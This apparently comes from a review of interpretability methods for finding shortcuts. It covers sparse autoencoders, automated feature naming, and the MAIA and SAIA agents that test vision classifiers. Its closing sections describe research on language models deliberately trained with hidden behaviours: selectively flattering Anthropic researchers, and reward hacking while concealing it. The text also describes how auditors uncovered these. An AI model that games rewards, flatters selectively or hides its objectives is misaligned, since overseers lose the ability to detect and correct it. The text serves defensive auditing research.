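$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(\text{TopK}\left(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\right)\right), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

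The $W$ terms are learned weights and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. The encoder gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. Each feature has a direction in the decoder. The rebuilt embedding $\hat{e}$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus the offset. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, $\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$.

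Suppose an embedding has three numbers, (1.2, 0.6, 0.7), and the SAE has four features, two of which can be active at once. If the encoder's scores are 1.2, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.9, TopK keeps the 1.2 and the 0.9. If those two features have the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the offset is zero, the decoder rebuilds (1.2, 0.54, 0.72), and the loss is 0.004. Some SAEs replace TopK with a penalty on the size of the feature values, which also pushes most of them to zero.

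The sparsity rule makes the features easier to interpret. A large collection of texts covers many concepts, but a single text contains only a few, so an SAE that can use only a few features per text tends to learn ones that match single concepts. Peng and colleagues list examples from an SAE trained on speeches in the US Congress, including the national debt, postal reform, and a person named Katie or Kathryn. A predefined list would be very unlikely to include the last of these.

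### Automatic naming

An SAE's features have no names. To name one, Movva and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten texts that activated the feature strongly and ten that activated it weakly, and asked for a concept that only the strong ones contained. GPT-4o-mini then read 100 strongly activating and 100 weakly activating texts and marked the ones that fitted the name. If it marked 80 of the strong texts and 20 of the weak ones, precision, recall and the F1 score that combines them would all be 0.80. The researchers generated three names for each feature and kept the one with the highest F1.

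The usefulness of a feature depends heavily on the name it is given. In a separate test on restaurant reviews, the researchers generated ten names for each of 20 features. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best names and 0.53 for the worst. Together, the best names explained 76% of the variation in star ratings and the worst explained 61%. For one feature, the best name, about disputes over bills and refunds, explained 10% of the variation by itself, while the worst, about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a problem, explained almost none. An auditor who saw only the worst name would probably have dismissed the feature.

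The weakly activating texts used in the score still activate the feature a little, so a name can score well even if it also fits thousands of texts that don't activate the feature at all.

### From headlines to named predictors

The main real-world test used headlines from Upworthy, a website that showed visitors different headlines for the same article at random and recorded how many people clicked. For each article, Movva and colleagues took the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates, and looked for concepts that predict which one won. They call their method HypotheSAEs:

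1. Train one SAE with 32 features and another with 256 on the embeddings of the training headlines.
2. For each pair, subtract one headline's feature values from the other's, and fit a regression that predicts the winner from the differences.
3. Ask a language model to name the features that the regression selects.
4. Have GPT-4o-mini mark which held-out headlines contain each named concept, and check whether these marks predict the winner.

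The selection in the second step comes from a penalty on the regression's weights. For a numerical target $y$, such as a star rating, the regression chooses weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\left\|y - Z\beta\right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

where $Z$ holds the feature values of all $N$ texts. The second term pushes many weights to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features. Movva and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ until 20 of the 288 features remained.

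The last step is the most useful safeguard, because it tests the names without using the SAE. On headlines, 15 of the 20 names were significant predictors after correcting for the 20 tests. Headlines got more clicks if they mentioned images or a feeling of surprise or shock, and fewer if they asked the reader a question or described something that helps a community. Each predictor was weak, with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.58, but all 20 together reached an AUC of 0.69. Since Upworthy assigned headlines at random, differences in wording caused the differences in clicks. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of surprise.

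The researchers compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic clusters the embeddings and names the clusters. NLParam trains a small network to predict the target and has a language model name its neurons. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks it for hypotheses. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table gives how many were significant, followed by how well all 20 predicted the target (AUC for headlines and speeches, share of variation explained for reviews).

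| Dataset and target | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, more clicks | 15; 0.69 | 1; 0.62 | 5; 0.66 | 3; 0.65 |
| Restaurant reviews, star rating | 15; 0.76 | 12; 0.65 | 11; 0.58 | 12; 0.78 |
| Speeches in Congress, party | 15; 0.70 | 10; 0.64 | 8; 0.65 | 5; 0.68 |

They also ran a test with known answers, like the studies that plant a shortcut. They labelled Wikipedia articles 1 if they belonged to any of the five most common categories and 0 otherwise, and did not give the methods the categories. The average F1 between the categories and the hypotheses was 0.58 for HypotheSAEs, 0.48 for BERTopic, and 0.15 for each of the other two. On bills from Congress, HypotheSAEs scored 0.67 and BERTopic 0.65. HypotheSAEs therefore has a modest advantage over BERTopic's clustering when the answer is a topic, which clustering is good at finding.

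### Finding a shortcut this way

Movva and colleagues predicted real outcomes, but to audit a trained model, someone would predict the model's output instead. The engineer with the knee X-ray model could train an SAE on one layer's activations, select the features that best predict the model's arthritis grade, and have an image-reading model name them. If one name mentioned letters in a corner, she could paste the hospital tag onto clean X-rays and see whether the grade changed.

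She would need that last step because a feature can predict the grade without the model using it. The penalty can also drop one of two features that carry nearly the same information, and the dropped feature could be the one that represents the tag. She could reduce the risk of missing the tag by reviewing more than 20 features, or by looking for features that predict the grade among patients with the same diagnosis.

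Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs to find spurious correlations in medical models, but only as a future use. The speeches in Congress come closer to an actual case. The strongest predictor of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", a routine procedural request. Speeches with the phrase were 30 percentage points more likely to be by Republicans than speeches without it. Two other significant predictors concerned committee hearings and the scheduling of votes. Republicans held the majority in that Congress, which met from 2005 to 2007, and the majority party manages the proceedings, so these features probably reflect which party was in charge rather than what Republicans believe. A classifier that relied on them would probably do worse after the majority changed hands.

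Nobody had listed these features in advance. The researchers confirmed the correlation on held-out speeches but don't describe it as a shortcut. To show that it is one, someone would need to run a trained party classifier on the same speeches with the phrase removed and check whether the correlation reverses in a Congress with a Democratic majority. BERTopic also found the procedural requests, so an SAE wasn't necessary to expose them.

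Developers often train language models on people's choices between two responses. Peng and colleagues describe another case, in which an SAE applied to such responses revealed that people often preferred toxic ones and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability. A model trained on those choices could learn both preferences, which is a reason to test the model but not evidence that it learned them.

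*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) suggests a more rigorous statistical approach, which takes features from an SAE already trained on an outside collection of text and applies formal tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses. Because the SAE is already trained, the list of features is fixed before anyone looks at the data being studied, and two auditors who use the same SAE start with the same list. However, a general collection may contain few examples of something as local as a hospital tag, so the SAE may have no feature for it.

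### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

SAEs have done badly in several large evaluations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared two classifiers on 113 detection tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. One was trained on a language model's activations and the other on the features of an SAE for the same model. The SAE classifier did no better, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts. Four simpler methods beat the SAE, including asking a language model whether the text contained the concept. Prompting also beat SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give SAE research a lower priority.

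Peng and colleagues argue that these evaluations test the wrong use. In all of them, the concept is an input that the researcher names and then tries to detect or make the model express, whereas in discovery the concept is the output. They give two examples where SAEs did well, HypotheSAEs and a study by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) of how a language model wrote a rhyming couplet. The couplet's first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which did end in "rabbit". Experiments that changed the model's internal state supported the conclusion that it had planned the rhyme.

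They plausibly attribute the difference to reconstruction, which loses information and so leaves a classifier that uses SAE features with less to work with than one that uses the original activations. For discovery, the SAE only has to suggest a concept, which researchers can then test directly. A feature that misses half the headlines that mention surprise is a poor detector of surprise, but it may still lead researchers to test for surprise.

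This argument covers only the SAE's wrong suggestions, which a direct test can reject. No one will test a concept that the SAE never suggested. The lost information therefore harms both detection and discovery, but the harm is harder to see in discovery. A weak detector scores poorly on labelled examples, whereas nothing in the results of a discovery search shows that a shortcut was missed.

### Whether the baseline was fair

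An obvious alternative to using an SAE is to show a language model some examples and ask for hypotheses. HypoGeniC does this, and it found fewer significant hypotheses than the SAE method of Movva and colleagues on all three real datasets, even though they allowed it up to 50 times the cost and running time of their own method. But HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses, while the stronger GPT-4o named the SAE's features, so some of the gap could come from the choice of language model.

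Counting significant hypotheses also favours methods whose suggestions don't overlap. HypoGeniC explained slightly more of the variation in star ratings, partly with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating. An auditor has little use for such hypotheses, so the count is a reasonable measure of what she needs. An earlier study used a language model to propose headline hypotheses and people to validate them. Its five hypotheses gave an AUC of 0.59, and adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.70, although a longer list has an advantage in this comparison. All 15 stayed significant.

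Peng and colleagues add that HypotheSAEs did better than selecting features directly from the embeddings, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. These comparisons are relevant, but all five position paper authors also wrote the HypotheSAEs paper. The work on rhyming doesn't compare discovery methods.

A fairer test would be to prompt a strong current language model for about as many distinct hypotheses as the SAE has features, which is several hundred, then apply the same regression to both lists. Movva and colleagues argue that language models can consider only a few examples at a time. That was a reasonable objection in early 2025, but it gets weaker as models improve. The SAE would probably still have one advantage in finding shortcuts, because it learns features from the data whether or not they make sense as explanations, while a language model may favour plausible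 ones. For now, HypotheSAEs is good evidence that SAEs can find predictors nobody specified, and weaker evidence that they do so better than prompting.

### Different runs, different features

If two SAEs learn different features from the same data, an auditor's list of concepts depends partly on chance. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs several times from different random starting points on the activations of two vision models and two language models. They matched features across runs and measured how similar their directions were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Their own method scored 0.84 on average, 17.6% above the average for six existing types of SAE, which implies about 0.71 for those.

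An average can hide how many features have no counterpart in other runs. For one vision model, only about 4,000 of a standard SAE's 12,288 features had close matches in the other runs, compared with about 9,000 of 12,288 for the new method.

One test used artificial data generated from a known list of directions to check whether each method recovered the list. A TopK SAE recovered 3,072 directions almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.98. With 12,288 directions, the similarity was 0.18, so the SAE had learned almost none of them.

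Choi and colleagues blame part of the problem on the encoder, which has to estimate all the feature values in one pass. Their method removes the encoder and searches for the best few feature values for each input separately, then updates the directions. The search's sparsity penalty makes the values too small, so they recalculate the values without the penalty. They also penalise features that are active together and point in similar directions. On the artificial data, the method recovered the true list almost perfectly in all 16 settings.

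Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are right, since a method could reach the same wrong list every time. But in the artificial data, more consistent methods also came closer to the true features (a correlation of 0.90 for the directions). The real models were small, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for models with billions of parameters. On the 113 concept detection tasks, the best single feature from their more consistent method did about as well as the best from ordinary SAEs.

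Inconsistency between SAE runs matters more to an auditor when she finds nothing. If one run produces a hospital-tag feature, she can test the tag by editing images, even if another run would have missed it. But if no feature looks suspicious, another run might still reveal a shortcut. Training several SAEs and pooling their features would help, though she would have more feature names to read.

### Splitting, absorption and rare features

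When an SAE has more features, a broad feature may split into narrower ones. Movva and colleagues describe how a feature for reviews that mention price could become separate features for high and low prices. A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. For example, a "tag" feature might stay inactive on tags from one hospital because another feature represents them, so an auditor who relied on the "tag" feature would miss those tags.

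Splitting can fill a short list with near-duplicates. Six of the 15 significant predictors for restaurant reviews concern bad service or staff behaviour, taking up places that less obvious predictors could have filled. A shortcut that splits into several features is also harder to notice, because each feature has only part of the effect.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) that SAEs are more stable than this suggests. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, only a few of which appear in each input. Under this assumption, they prove that an SAE with the right sparsity approximately recovers the most common features, and that a larger SAE also recovers some less common ones. To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features,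 about 70% of the features had matches in every larger SAE. When two SAEs were trained on different kinds of data, 26% to 59% of their features matched. Some broad features disappeared in larger SAEs and returned in still larger ones.

These results are consistent with those of Choi and colleagues, who compared runs with different random starting points, mostly on smaller models. Both groups found that many features recur and many don't. If the theory is right that SAEs learn the most common features first, an SAE might have to be very large to help find shortcuts whose signals are as rare as some of the triggers that Casper and colleagues planted.

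### What never reaches the list

Movva and colleagues measured how much predictive information each step of their method loses. On headlines, the largest loss came from replacing the original embeddings with all 288 SAE features, which lowered the AUC for predicting clicks by 0.08. The method can't name whatever predictive information the features leave out. A larger SAE didn't help, possibly because there were too few headlines to train it. On restaurant reviews, most of the loss came from naming the features, and on speeches, from keeping only 20 of the 4,096 features. An auditor could run the same check by predicting a model's output from its activations and then from the SAE features. A large gap would indicate that the list of concepts is incomplete, although a small gap wouldn't rule out a shortcut that affects few images.

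Some concepts can't match a single feature, however well training goes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs and a feature as the region where it is active. In an SAE that uses ReLU without TopK, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A single feature can therefore separate a concept $C$ from all the other inputs $D_C$ only if

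$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\text{Conv}(D_C)} = \varnothing$$

where $\text{Conv}$ fills in all the space between the points of a set, and the bar adds the edge of the resulting region.

Suppose X-rays differ only in brightness, on a scale from 1 to 9, and that 4 to 6 is normal. No single threshold separates the normal X-rays, because abnormal ones lie on both sides. Two features can pick them out together, one active above 3.5 and the other below 6.5. But features that must all be active at once can't pick out the badly exposed X-rays, because any region they define that contains both ends of the scale also contains the middle. If a model used bad exposure as a shortcut, an auditor who named features one at a time would see "bright" and "dark" and have to connect them herself.

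TopK can also leave out a concept that is present, because a feature with a positive score is still inactive if $k$ other features score higher. In an X-ray with many strong findings, the feature for a faint tag might be inactive.

Inputs unlike the training data cause a different error. A boundary that correctly separates the known concepts may also include regions where the SAE saw no examples. A new artifact that falls in such a region will activate an existing feature, so an auditor who relies on the feature's name could mistake the artifact for a concept she already considers harmless.

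Even when the SAE has learned the right feature, there may be no word for it. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument by Hewitt and others that machines have concepts that human vocabulary can't name. Automatic naming still returns a phrase for such a feature, but the phrase should get a low F1. An auditor who discards features with low-scoring names would lose these features, so it would be better to keep any that strongly predict the model's output and look at the images that activate them.

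## Agents that propose and test explanations of vision models

Clustering and sparse autoencoders produce lists of candidate features, and someone then has to test whether the model relies on each one. An investigator agent, which is a language model with tools, does both jobs. It proposes an explanation of another model's behaviour, runs an experiment, and uses the result to decide what to try next.

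*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an early agent of this kind. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a model that reads text and images, to write short programs that call tools. One tool finds the 15 ImageNet images that most activate a chosen neuron. Others generate an image from a description or edit an existing one, so MAIA can check whether a neuron that responds to a bowtie on a pet also responds to one on a child. To limit confirmation bias, MAIA can use a fresh copy of GPT-4V, without access to the earlier experiments, to describe what a set of images has in common.

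The researchers tested MAIA on a classifier that had learned to tell four dog breeds apart partly by their backgrounds. MAIA examined the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed wherever the dog was. A new classifier that used only those 22 was right 83.7% of the time when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1% for the original. Keeping the 22 neurons with the largest weights gave only 75.7%, so the improvement depended on which neurons MAIA chose as well as on using fewer. However, the researchers had instructed MAIA to look for robust neurons, and a dog's background is one of the best-known shortcuts.

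Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed a person to guide it, because it tended to favour its own hypotheses and draw conclusions from a few images.

### One run, step by step

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, tried to correct this by making the agent test its own conclusions. Their agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and uses only the scores the vision model gives to images, so it doesn't need access to that model's internals. The user supplies the vision model and a target, such as "suit", and SAIA looks for attributes that raise or lower the score while the target stays in the picture.

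A poster by Li and colleagues shows a run of SAIA on a suit detector. SAIA began with the images that scored highest (0.82, 0.79 and 0.75 for the three on the poster) and proposed that the detector prefers black suits. Three test images scored 0.75, 0.63 and 0.22. It then tried suits in corporate settings, which scored 0.83, 0.39 and 0.76, and concluded that the detector relies on corporate settings, although one of the three images contradicted this, as had also happened in the test of black suits.

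MAIA would have stopped at this conclusion, but SAIA first has to turn it into a prediction. A separate language model writes ten descriptions of images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All 20 descriptions include a suit, but only the first ten include the corporate setting. An image generator produces the images, the detector scores them, and SAIA compares the two groups' average scores. If the averages are far enough apart, the run ends.

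In this case, some corporate images scored high and others scored low. SAIA resumed experimenting, using the 20 images, their scores and the ten real images with the highest scores. The instructions for this stage attribute the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist", perhaps to make it easier to reject. SAIA tested suits at a 45-degree angle, then suits on men and on women, and concluded that the detector relies on a man wearing the suit. This time the poster's examples scored 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72 where SAIA expected high scores, and 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17 where it expected low ones. The conclusion was probably right, since the researchers had built the suit detector to have that dependence.

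SAIA runs at most ten rounds of experiment and self-check, then returns the conclusion that best matched the model's behaviour. Most runs took two to four rounds. Ten rounds cost about $3 and take between 10 and 20 minutes each, so an auditor could run the agent many times.

### 130 detectors with a planted dependence

To check SAIA's conclusions, Li and colleagues assembled 130 models from existing parts, so that they knew what each one depended on. Studies of planted artifacts usually train networks on altered images instead. Each of the 130 models combines an object detector with a second detector that checks for an attribute. For most attributes, the second detector is SigLIP, which measures how well an image matches a phrase such as "a red bus". For gender and age, it is FairFace, which estimates both from faces.

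The 18 kinds of dependence count every colour and every setting separately. The researchers' lists contain 131 combinations, one more than the stated total:

| Attribute | Combinations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting (kitchen, living room, office, wilderness, city, beach) | 33 | A bird on a beach |
| Colour (red, green, blue, black, white) | 25 | A red bus |
| State of the object | 7 | A vase with flowers in it |
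| Material (wood, ceramic) | 6 | A wooden bench |
| Gender or age, following a stereotype | 30 | A tie on a man |
| Gender or age, reversed | 30 | A tie on a woman |

If $O(x)$ is the object detector's score for an image $x$, the combined model's score is

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a random number from 0 to 0.1} & \text{if the object is absent} \\ O(x) & \text{if the object and the attribute are present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if only the object is present} \end{cases}$$

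The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the dependence. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a bird detector that scores a bird on a beach at 0.80 scores the same bird in a forest at 0.08, about the same as an image with no bird. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the bird in the forest scores 0.40.

The paper's main text gives a different rule. It multiplies the score by $\alpha$ but also describes a higher $\alpha$ as a stronger dependence, which is inconsistent because multiplying by 0.9 would leave the score almost unchanged. The appendix is also inconsistent. It labels $\alpha = 1$ "no discount", which fits multiplying by $\alpha$, but describes accuracy collapsing as $\alpha$ rises above 0.5, which fits multiplying by $1-\alpha$. The poster gives the formula above, and the results support it, because every method predicted the models' behaviour better at 0.9 than at 0.5. The mistake affects only the reading of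 the 0.9 results, since both rules halve the score at 0.5.

### How much the self-check helped

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives. The first describes the highest-scoring images without running experiments, as the earlier system MILAN does. The second is an agent like MAIA, with the same tools and language model as SAIA but no self-check. The third runs ten of these agents independently and keeps the best answer, to control for the possibility that SAIA does better simply because it gets more attempts.

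They measured how well each description predicted the model's scores on 20 new generated images, ten expected to score high and ten low. If nine of the first ten scored high and seven of the others scored low, the predictiveness score would be 16/20, or 0.80, while guessing would give about 0.50. SAIA's predictiveness rose over its rounds, overtook all three alternatives by what the researchers call a significant margin, and came close to that of the correct description. Every method scored lower at $\alpha = 0.5$, where even a correct description predicts less well because a bird detected confidently in a forest can outscore one detected with low confidence on a beach.

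This comparison favours SAIA because SAIA uses its rounds to improve almost the same quantity that the comparison measures. The group of ten agents is the fairest baseline, since the researchers also chose its answer by predictiveness.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 the correct description and two candidates, one from SAIA and one from an alternative, and asked which candidate was closer in meaning. At $\alpha = 0.9$, GPT-4 chose SAIA's 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the alternative. The preference was weaker at $\alpha = 0.5$. This advantage is modest, since 50% would mean no preference. GPT-4 would choose SAIA's descriptions about 60% of the time if they were clearly better for one model in five and equally good for the rest. In an earlier test, people who compared descriptions of 85 artificial neurons preferred MAIA's to MILAN's 73% of the time.

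Neither measure gives the share of planted dependences that SAIA named correctly. A judge choosing between two descriptions must pick one even if both are wrong, and a wrong description can predict well if its attribute often appears with the right one. An auditor would want to know the share named correctly, but Li and colleagues report it only for a smaller test with ten models.

### When either of two attributes is enough

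For this test, Li and colleagues chose five targets with two attributes each, such as a wooden bench on a beach. They built two detectors per target, one that gives a full score only if both attributes are present and one that gives it if at least one is.

| Detector | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both attributes | SAIA | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Needs both attributes | Like MAIA | 20% | 80% | 0% |
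| Needs either attribute | SAIA | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Needs either attribute | Like MAIA | 60% | 40% | 0% |

SAIA found both attributes in four of the five detectors that need both, and in one of the five where either is enough. With only five detectors of each type, one detector changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA does badly on the second type because it stops once it has found one attribute. That can explain only one of its four failures, because in the other three SAIA found neither attribute. Li and colleagues also note that the agent has more trouble isolating the attributes and sometimes reports something that tends to occur with them instead. For the bench, it concluded that the detector responds most strongly to traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Such benches are often wooden, and a beach is a natural setting,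 so the answer was close but included neither attribute.

The reason for the difficulty is easier to see in the scores. Suppose the bench detector gives every bench 0.80 before any discount, and $\alpha$ is 0.9:

| Bench | Needs both | Needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden, on a beach | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wooden, in a park | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Metal, on a beach | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Metal, in a park | 0.08 | 0.08 |

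An agent might start with a high-scoring image, such as the wooden bench on a beach, and change one attribute at a time. If the detector needs both the wood and the beach, changing either one cuts the score to 0.08, which shows that the attribute matters. If either one is enough, the score stays at 0.80 whether the agent moves the bench to a park or makes it metal, so the agent would wrongly conclude that neither the setting nor the material matters.

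Starting from the metal bench in the park reverses the problem. Adding either attribute raises the score if one is enough, but adding only one doesn't raise it if the detector needs both. To find both kinds of dependence, an auditor therefore has to add attributes to images that lack them and remove attributes from images that have them.

The self-check doesn't reliably catch a missing attribute. Suppose SAIA concludes that the detector prefers wooden benches, and the image generator puts two of the ten metal benches on a beach. The wooden benches average 0.80 and the metal ones 0.22, a gap large enough that the run would probably end. The description would predict 18 of the 20 images correctly even though it omits the beach setting, which is half of the dependence.

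If an agent reports only one of two features that each raise a classifier's score, an audit can leave a shortcut in place after it has apparently been fixed. Suppose a pneumonia classifier raises its score if an X-ray carries a certain hospital tag or looks as though it came from a portable machine. The agent reports only the tag, and the hospital crops it out of every image. The classifier still overestimates the risk for patients X-rayed at the bedside, and its users now have a reason to trust it. Alternatively, the auditor may check the agent's report by cropping the tag from X-rays that have both features, see no change in the score, and wrongly reject a correct finding.

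Li and colleagues propose that future agents follow a tree of experiments that makes them keep looking for further attributes. A cheaper precaution is to rerun SAIA, at $3 a run, with only images that lack the attributes it has already found, until a run finds nothing new.

### Findings on CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models without planted dependences. For CLIP, they measured the similarity score between an image and a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". For YOLOv8, which they used to detect objects for self-driving cars, they measured the model's confidence in detecting a target. SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also concluded that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and favours 45-degree and rear views of bikers. The researchers describe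 these dependences as previously unreported.

To confirm them, they selected real photographs that had the attribute and others that lacked it, then compared the average scores.

| Model and target | Generated, with attribute | Generated, without | Real, with attribute | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
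| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All five differences have the expected direction on real photographs, which Li and colleagues call strong support. That seems right for YOLOv8 but too strong for CLIP. CLIP's gap shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01 for wine glasses and from 0.05 to 0.02 for teachers, and the table doesn't include margins of error or the number of photographs. Whether a gap of 0.02 matters also depends on how close the scores for competing phrases are. YOLOv8's gaps grow on real photographs, and its average of 0.07 for pedestrians without the attribute means that it barely detects them.

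Even for YOLOv8, the photographs show an association but not its cause, because they are unedited and the two groups can differ in other ways. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk may be farther from the camera or partly hidden behind parked cars, either of which would lower the score. The paper and the poster also explain the pedestrian scores differently. The paper attributes them to crosswalks, while the poster attributes them to people walking side-on in places where they cross the street. The researchers could separate these explanations by removing the crosswalk from real photographs and leaving the pedestrian unchanged.

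Whether a classroom counts as a shortcut for "teacher" depends on the task, as it does for the basketball jerseys that ACE found. Li and colleagues leave that judgement to the model's users.

### What the agent can think of

Unlike an auditor with a fixed concept set, SAIA can add new ideas as results come in, but a language model generates all of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model's priors may narrow the hypotheses it generates. They think this likely explains why SAIA did worse on detectors with reversed stereotypes, such as a tie detector that gives higher scores when women wear the ties.

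The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The image generator has a similar bias, and drew a man almost every time the researchers asked for "a person wearing a tie". When all the test images show men, a tie detector's score doesn't vary with gender, so the agent has no evidence that gender matters. In one experiment on a tie detector that prefers men, the researchers altered the image requests so that the proportion of men ranged from 0% to 100%. SAIA found the dependence on gender every time but needed more rounds when the generator favoured men. The predictiveness score also relies on generated images, so a correct description of a reversed stereotype could score lower if the generator draws it badly.

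Reversing a stereotype only mildly tests an agent's ability to think of unexpected biases, because the attribute stays the same. An agent that thinks of comparing men and women will find a preference in either direction with one experiment. An attribute that wouldn't occur to the agent at all would be a harder test, but SAIA's instructions make such attributes rare in this benchmark. They list kinds of bias to consider, including settings, race, gender, age, lighting and camera angle, and give two examples of a good answer, a classifier that prefers white dogs and one that prefers surfboards on a beach. Settings, gender, age and colour account for 118 of the 131 combinations. Li and colleagues say that SAIA doesn't work from a predefined set of attributes, which is true of the exact answers but less true of the categories.

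They also measured how varied SAIA's hypotheses were. The average similarity between two hypotheses for the same detector was 0.073, compared with 0.094 between the correct descriptions of different detectors. The hypotheses were therefore slightly more varied, which is surprising because those for one detector all concern the same object. Even so, a varied list can omit the attribute the detector relies on.

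A more basic limit is that every answer in the benchmark is a phrase or a demographic label, because the second detector needs one. The benchmark therefore can't include a dependence that people have no words for. It also doesn't test imperceptible features, because SAIA and its judges work with attributes that people can see in a picture. Other evaluations have a similar limit. MAIA's artificial neurons respond only to simple concepts that a text-guided detector can find. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to label neurons over several attempts, and checks the labels on six ImageNet classes whose features an earlier project had already sorted into spurious and relevant.

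SAIA's experiments also depend on words, because it tests an idea by describing it to an image generator or editor. Li and colleagues expect poor images for rare concepts. The engineer with the knee X-ray model could start SAIA with her own X-rays, and it might notice a tag in the highest-scoring ones. To test the tag's effect, it would need software that can add a tag to an X-ray without changing the bones. If the shortcut were a faint graininess near the joint, SAIA might not be able to describe it to the software.

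### Counting everything a caption mentions

Another way to depend less on a language model's guesses is to count what appears in the images a model ranks highly, without proposing hypotheses first. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a captioning model to describe every image in a collection, extracts the things the captions mention, and has the model under audit rank the images for a query such as "person". If smiling faces are more common among the top-ranked images than in the whole collection, the model favours them for that query. For one image-text model, AIMv2, the share of images captioned "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points higher among the top results for "person" than in the collection, and 16.8 points higher in a second collection. Across several models, 14 of 15 such associations had the same direction in both collections.

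The captions needn't be accurate. Suppose the captioner mentions a feature in a fraction $a$ of the images that have it and in a fraction $b$ of those that don't. If $\Delta$ is the true difference in how common the feature is, the expected difference in the captions is

$$\Delta_{\text{obs}} = (a - b)\,\Delta$$

If smiles are 20 points more common among the top results than among the rest, and the captioner mentions them in 70% of smiling faces and 10% of others, the captions show a difference of only 12 points. They understate the difference but get its direction right, provided that the captioner is equally accurate on both groups.

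The method misses any feature the captioner never mentions, because $a$ and $b$ in the formula are then both 0, and so is the observed difference, however strongly the model favours the feature. Captions tend to describe people and objects, and seldom mention the exposure of a photograph or a strip of padding at its edge. Parent and colleagues also don't alter any images, so their method finds only associations. An agent such as SAIA would still be useful for testing which of these the model relies on.

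Agents are better suited to labelling a shortlist of features than a full list. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to label the concepts inside a model, with up to 25 rounds per concept. Labelling the 4,096 features of a medium-sized sparse autoencoder this way could take about 100,000 rounds.

Better language models should widen the range of ideas an agent proposes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and the research agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) runs a similar loop on the later Claude Opus 4.1, though it explains components inside a model instead of auditing an image classifier. A stronger agent might also think of adding attributes, not just removing them, which would help with detectors that respond to either of two attributes.

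Access to a model's internal state could in principle point the agent to a feature it hadn't considered. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports no clear gains so far from giving agents tools such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

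## Agents that search language models for planted hidden behaviours

Language models can also have faults that nobody thought to test for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to give only positive feedback to people who say they do research at Anthropic, an AI company, and ordinary feedback to everyone else. An auditor who never mentions Anthropic sees normal answers, just as the engineer with the knee X-ray model sees nothing unusual on X-rays that lack the tag. The auditor has not been told about the behaviour and cannot try every possible prompt.

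### From human teams to agents

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early blind exercise of this kind. They gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways that people don't want, and then trained it to conceal the objective. Four teams of people who didn't know the objective investigated the model with auditing tools, and three found it. Sheshadri and colleagues adopted two of the techniques. One has the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other has it continue plain text. Both may reveal information that the model has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant.

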